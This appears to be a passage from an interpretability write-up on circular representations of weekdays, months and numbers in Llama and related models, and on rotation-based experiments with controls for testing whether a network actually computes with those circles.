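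Llama does use circles for this sum, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its MLP, that write to these circles. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as we would expect if it had lost a wave of period 2.

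Moving weekday questions into ordinary sums gave numbers that were consistently four too high if Monday counts as 1, and the researchers don't know why Llama has this offset. They tested only this model, and only on questions that count forwards. They also did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

The month circle may therefore come from word co-occurrence, and the model does not use it to add the months. The circle could still help identify the starting month or express the answer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only angles had little effect when the change targeted the input, but worked consistently in later layers when it targeted the output. This fits a model that adds numbers first and then converts the result back to a position on the circle.

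### Why removing a circle is not enough

Suppose a network stores the weekdays as a heptagon in one plane. It identifies the day by finding the nearest corner, then looks up the answer in a table of 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and an offset from 0 to 6. Removing the plane would reduce the network to guessing. Moving Monday to Thursday's corner would shift every answer by three days, exactly as it would if the network computed its answers by rotation.

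Yet this network doesn't use the circle's order. We could put the days at the corners in any order, rearrange the table to match, and get the same answers. Removing the plane shows that it contains information the network needs, but removing seven unordered labels would show the same thing. The experiments in which Engels and colleagues altered the month circle have the same problem, because changing the starting month should change the answer whether the model rotates a circle or adds in base 10.

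The opposite mistake is to assume that a network doesn't use structure it inherited from its data. A network could copy the heptagon from word counts and then learn to compute by rotating it. The base-10 circles in Llama may be an example, because their shorter periods match those in the raw counts of numbers, and the 28 neurons use them to add.

Testing positions between the corners can show whether a network treats the points as separate labels or as parts of a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's representation of a weekday steadily around the ring at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the model behaved as if it had seven separate states. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. These results complicate the proposal in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*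 (2026) to change a model's behaviour by moving along such curves.

The gaps between days do not seem to represent times of day either. Early and late hours shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a day along the ring barely changed the hour that Llama predicted for a train. Moving it equally far off the ring, in the direction that separates late hours from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

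### Rotating the phase

A direct test rotates the circle and predicts the new answer in advance. Let h be the network's vector at one layer and token, μ the average of such vectors, and Q a matrix whose two perpendicular columns of length 1 span the plane of the circle. The altered vector is

h′ = h + Q(R(θ) − I)Qᵀ(h − μ),

where R(θ) rotates a pair of coordinates by θ and I leaves them unchanged. This turns the item round the circle and keeps its distance from the centre and everything outside the plane. If the circle is flattened, the researcher should first rescale the two coordinates. For a wave of frequency k over N items, the angle θ = 2πks/N should move the answer by s items.

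A network with several frequencies needs a matching rotation for each. In the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, rotating the phase of a by θ at one frequency should change that frequency's contribution from cos(w(a + b − c)) to cos(w(a + b − c) + θ). With five equally weighted frequencies, rotating only one by half a circle should lower the original answer's score from 5 to 3. The algorithm predicts the scores of all 113 answers, and comparing these with the network's scores is a much stricter test than checking whether accuracy falls.

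Fractions of a step distinguish rotation from a table of labels:

| Change to the network | If it adds by rotation | If it looks up labels |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the plane | The answer is lost | The answer is lost |
| Rotate a by one whole step | The answer moves by one | The answer moves by one |
| Rotate a by half a step | Two neighbouring answers tie | The answer depends on how the network assigns points between labels |
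| Rotate a forwards and b backwards by half a step | The answer stays the same | The two changes need not cancel |

The last row is especially informative because addition by rotation depends only on the sum of the two angles. It applies when both numbers lie on circles of the same frequency, as in modular addition.

A control should move the vector about as far as the original rotation does. A random plane in a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only 0.05% of the variance, so rotating by the same angle in that plane would hardly move the vector. One control should therefore move the vector equally far in a random plane. But a long move in a direction that normally varies little could disrupt the network for unrelated reasons, so another control should rotate a different plane with about the same variance as the original. Rotating the original circle backwards is a useful third control,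 because it moves the vector exactly as far in the same plane but the predicted answer is different.

Feucht and colleagues came close to this test. They fitted probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on ordinary addition, then used them to set the phases in month, weekday and hour questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June, and across the three tasks the outputs generally changed to the predicted answers. Because the probes were not fitted to those tasks, this is good evidence that the tasks share a Fourier code. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so circles of natural size may not be enough to override the rest of the network.

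If rotating the circle doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second copy of the information or may have already used the circle in an earlier layer. In Llama, the weekday circle persists at the weekday's token in later layers, but replacing that token's whole vector no longer affects the answer after about layer 17. Rotating the circle after that layer would wrongly suggest that the model never uses it.
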